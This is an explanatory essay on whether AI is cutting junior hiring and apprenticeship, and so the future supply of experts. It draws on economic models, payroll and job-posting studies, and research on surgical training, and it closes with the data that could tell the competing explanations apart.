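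| Years from now | Juniors qualifying each year | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 20 | 900 |
| 20 | 20 | 800 |

For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because the juniors who qualify during that time started before the cut. After that it falls by 20 a year. If employers notice in year 12 and go back to taking on 40 juniors a year, the extra ones won't qualify until year 22, when only 760 experts are left. An intake of 40 would then keep the number at 760, and employers would have to take on more than that to get back to 1,000.

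The Brookings essay makes the same argument about the whole economy. It argues that much of what firms now gain from AI comes from people who developed their judgement before AI existed, and that those people are "a stock, not a flow". It predicts that the senior experts of the 2040s will have thinner judgement than today's. But it doesn't estimate how many experts the economy will need by then, and the size of any shortage depends as much on demand as on supply.

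### What the economic models assume

Economists have built several models of how AI could reduce the supply of expertise. The models lay out what would have to be true for this to happen, but they can't show that it is happening.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when employers would still want apprentices. They assume that apprentices have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they have to work in exchange for it. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two opposite effects of AI on this exchange. AI does the menial tasks, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", as Rayo puts it. But it also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives apprentices more to learn and makes advanced ones more valuable to the firm.

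In Garicano and Rayo's model, the outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, or about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice produces £40,000 of work a year, the trained person has to produce about £109,000. Now suppose AI improves, so that a novice has to produce £60,000 to outperform it, while the trained person's output rises to £150,000. Both are more productive, but the ratio has dropped to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. The 2.72 threshold comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of law firms.

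Under those assumptions, a government could help by lending trainees money or paying part of their wages. Garicano says that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. In the example above, 90% of the junior's wages would be £36,000 a year, more than enough to cover the firm's loss of £27,500.

Even if employers keep hiring juniors, it matters who trains them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each beginner works for one expert and reaches that expert's level of skill. Beginners compete to work for the best experts, but their wages can't fall below zero. When AI takes over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, and some of those beginners go to weaker experts instead. Output rises at once, but the best methods then spread more slowly. This can happen even if the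 number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall.

Ide also describes how AI could instead increase the number of beginners a leading expert trains. Suppose the expert runs two projects with five beginners on each. If AI cuts the number needed to three per project, the expert trains six people instead of ten. But if AI also saves enough supervision time for the expert to run four projects, the total rises to 12. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the loss of places better than experts taking on more projects, but says there is little direct evidence on whether juniors are moving to weaker mentors.

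*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice affects people's incentive to learn. Someone who studies investment learns general facts, such as how bonds work, and also works out what suits their own circumstances. The general knowledge eventually benefits other people, but the learner has no reason to take that into account. If an AI agent recommends a suitable portfolio, the person can reasonably stop studying, and so adds a little less to the shared stock of knowledge. In the model, if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice is still good.

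That result depends on strong assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates some new knowledge, and find that the collapse is then only partial. The original assumption already looks wrong, at least in mathematics, where AI models have produced new results. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins adds that the model has no overlapping generations, which leaves out older people who could pass on what they know. But automation can still slow the spread of knowledge in Ide's model, which does include overlapping generations.

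### Junior hiring since 2022

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper used records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, to compare jobs by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. After ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

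The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an August 2026 update by the same researchers, uses a simpler measure of the gap, which rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Since November 2022, the number of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the jobs more exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest, leaving the ratio between the two groups about 19% lower (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more were leaving.

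The update also reports that employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on documented knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. If that pattern holds, employers are paying for knowledge that people gain through practice while hiring fewer of the young workers who would gain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

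Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing is good. Vacancies in the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The paper also shows how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem only for the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and dismisses nobody for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

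In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. But they concede part of the point about timing. When they allow for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. Interest rates explain the later fall less well, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

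Remote work is another possible cause. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires who were juniors had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. About five points of that decline came before ChatGPT was released, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The jobs most exposed to AI are also usually the easiest to do from home (a correlation of 0.77), which makes the two causes hard to separate. Still, remote work explained the decline better than exposure to AI did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work.

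If Lambert and Schindler are right, the training bargain is still in trouble, but because of remote work. The Irish Times (2026) explains that juniors need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone is at home. Employers can therefore have two reasons not to hire juniors, because remote work makes them more expensive to teach and AI makes their work less valuable.

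Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. But a law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment figures can't show whether graduates are getting jobs that train them. Counts of entry-level jobs can mislead too, because a job that goes to an experienced worker doesn't train a new expert. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed in which 30% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least ten years' experience.

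AI has probably reduced junior hiring in jobs exposed to it since about 2024, but nobody can yet say by how much. The future supply of experts depends more on how many juniors go unhired than on why. Someone whom no firm hired in 2023 because interest rates were high won't be an expert in 2033 either. The reason does affect whether hiring recovers, because it should pick up when interest rates fall but may not if AI is doing the work.

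### Surgeons who no longer needed help

Juniors can also keep their jobs but lose the chance to practice. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, described this among trainee surgeons. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years comparing robotic with traditional open surgery at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so residents take part early and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, one surgeon can control all the instruments from a console, and the resident mostly watches. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara.

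A small minority became skilled anyway, by bending the rules. They started specialising in robotic surgery at medical school, to the detriment of their general education, and spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings. They also found ways to operate on patients with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning. It is a poor model for hospitals because patients bear some of the risk.

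Beane relied on observation and interviews and did not test the surgeons' skill. The robots were also tools under a surgeon's control, unlike AI agents. Residents lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help, just as a junior programmer does when a senior programmer gives a bug to an agent instead. The hospitals kept employing residents, so this loss would not have appeared in payroll records.

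### Why there may be no shortage

People who expect no shortage can argue that AI will train experts faster, but faster training wouldn't make up for a halved intake. It is possible that AI will speed up training, since the learning experiments show that it can help or harm beginners depending on how they use it. If training took five years instead of ten, employers could correct a shortage in half the time, and each expert's career would last 30 years instead of 25. In the example, 40 new experts a year with 25-year careers add up to 1,000 experts, while 20 a year with 30-year careers would eventually add up to only 600.

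Juniors may also move on to harder work sooner. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the tasks were standardised, and told the others that the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. Employers may therefore still want juniors who can do complex work. However, the question was hypothetical, and beginners have traditionally developed the judgement such work requires by doing standardised tasks.

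One way to train new experts is to have juniors practise on AI's output. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible call-centre career in which a worker first takes the calls AI can't handle, then judges the quality of AI's answers, then designs its conversations, and finally manages the operation. Each step would build judgement. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find experts elsewhere.

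The most important objection is that demand for human experts may fall as fast as the supply. In Rost and Stephany's study, 25% of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and 10% expected an increase. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect an increase. For entry-level staff, 31% expected a reduction and 6% an increase. Most managers expected no effect on either group.

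In the example with 1,000 experts, there would be no shortage if demand fell by about 1.1% a year, because by year twenty the industry would need only the 800 experts it had. A fall of that size is easy to imagine given how fast AI is improving. Employers who kept hiring trainees at the old rate would then be training people for ten years for jobs that no longer existed. But if cheaper work led customers to want more of it, and demand for experts grew by 1% a year, the industry would need about 1,220 experts by year twenty and have 800.

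### Data that would tell these apart

| Possibility | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| A shortage of experts is coming | Fewer beginners start, they progress no faster, and experts' pay later rises |
| AI trains people faster | Beginners reach an expert standard in fewer years, including on tests without AI |
| Juniors do harder work sooner | Entry-level jobs involve more judgement, and beginners get those jobs |
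| Demand falls with supply | Experts' pay and vacancies stay flat or fall, even as fewer people qualify |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, and Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend also tracking pay, vacancies and the tasks juniors do. Comparing firms would help identify the cause of the fall in junior hiring. If remote work is to blame, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office, even if they use a lot of AI.

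None of these sources shows whether juniors are becoming experts. To find out, researchers would need to follow individuals from their first job and record who trained them, how much of the work they did themselves, and how long they took to work without supervision. Experts' pay would be a poor early warning, because in the example nothing would push it up for ten years. Differences in how fast juniors progress could appear within two or three years. Professions that already examine their trainees, such as accountancy and surgery, could begin by adding a practical test without AI and comparing the results from year to year.
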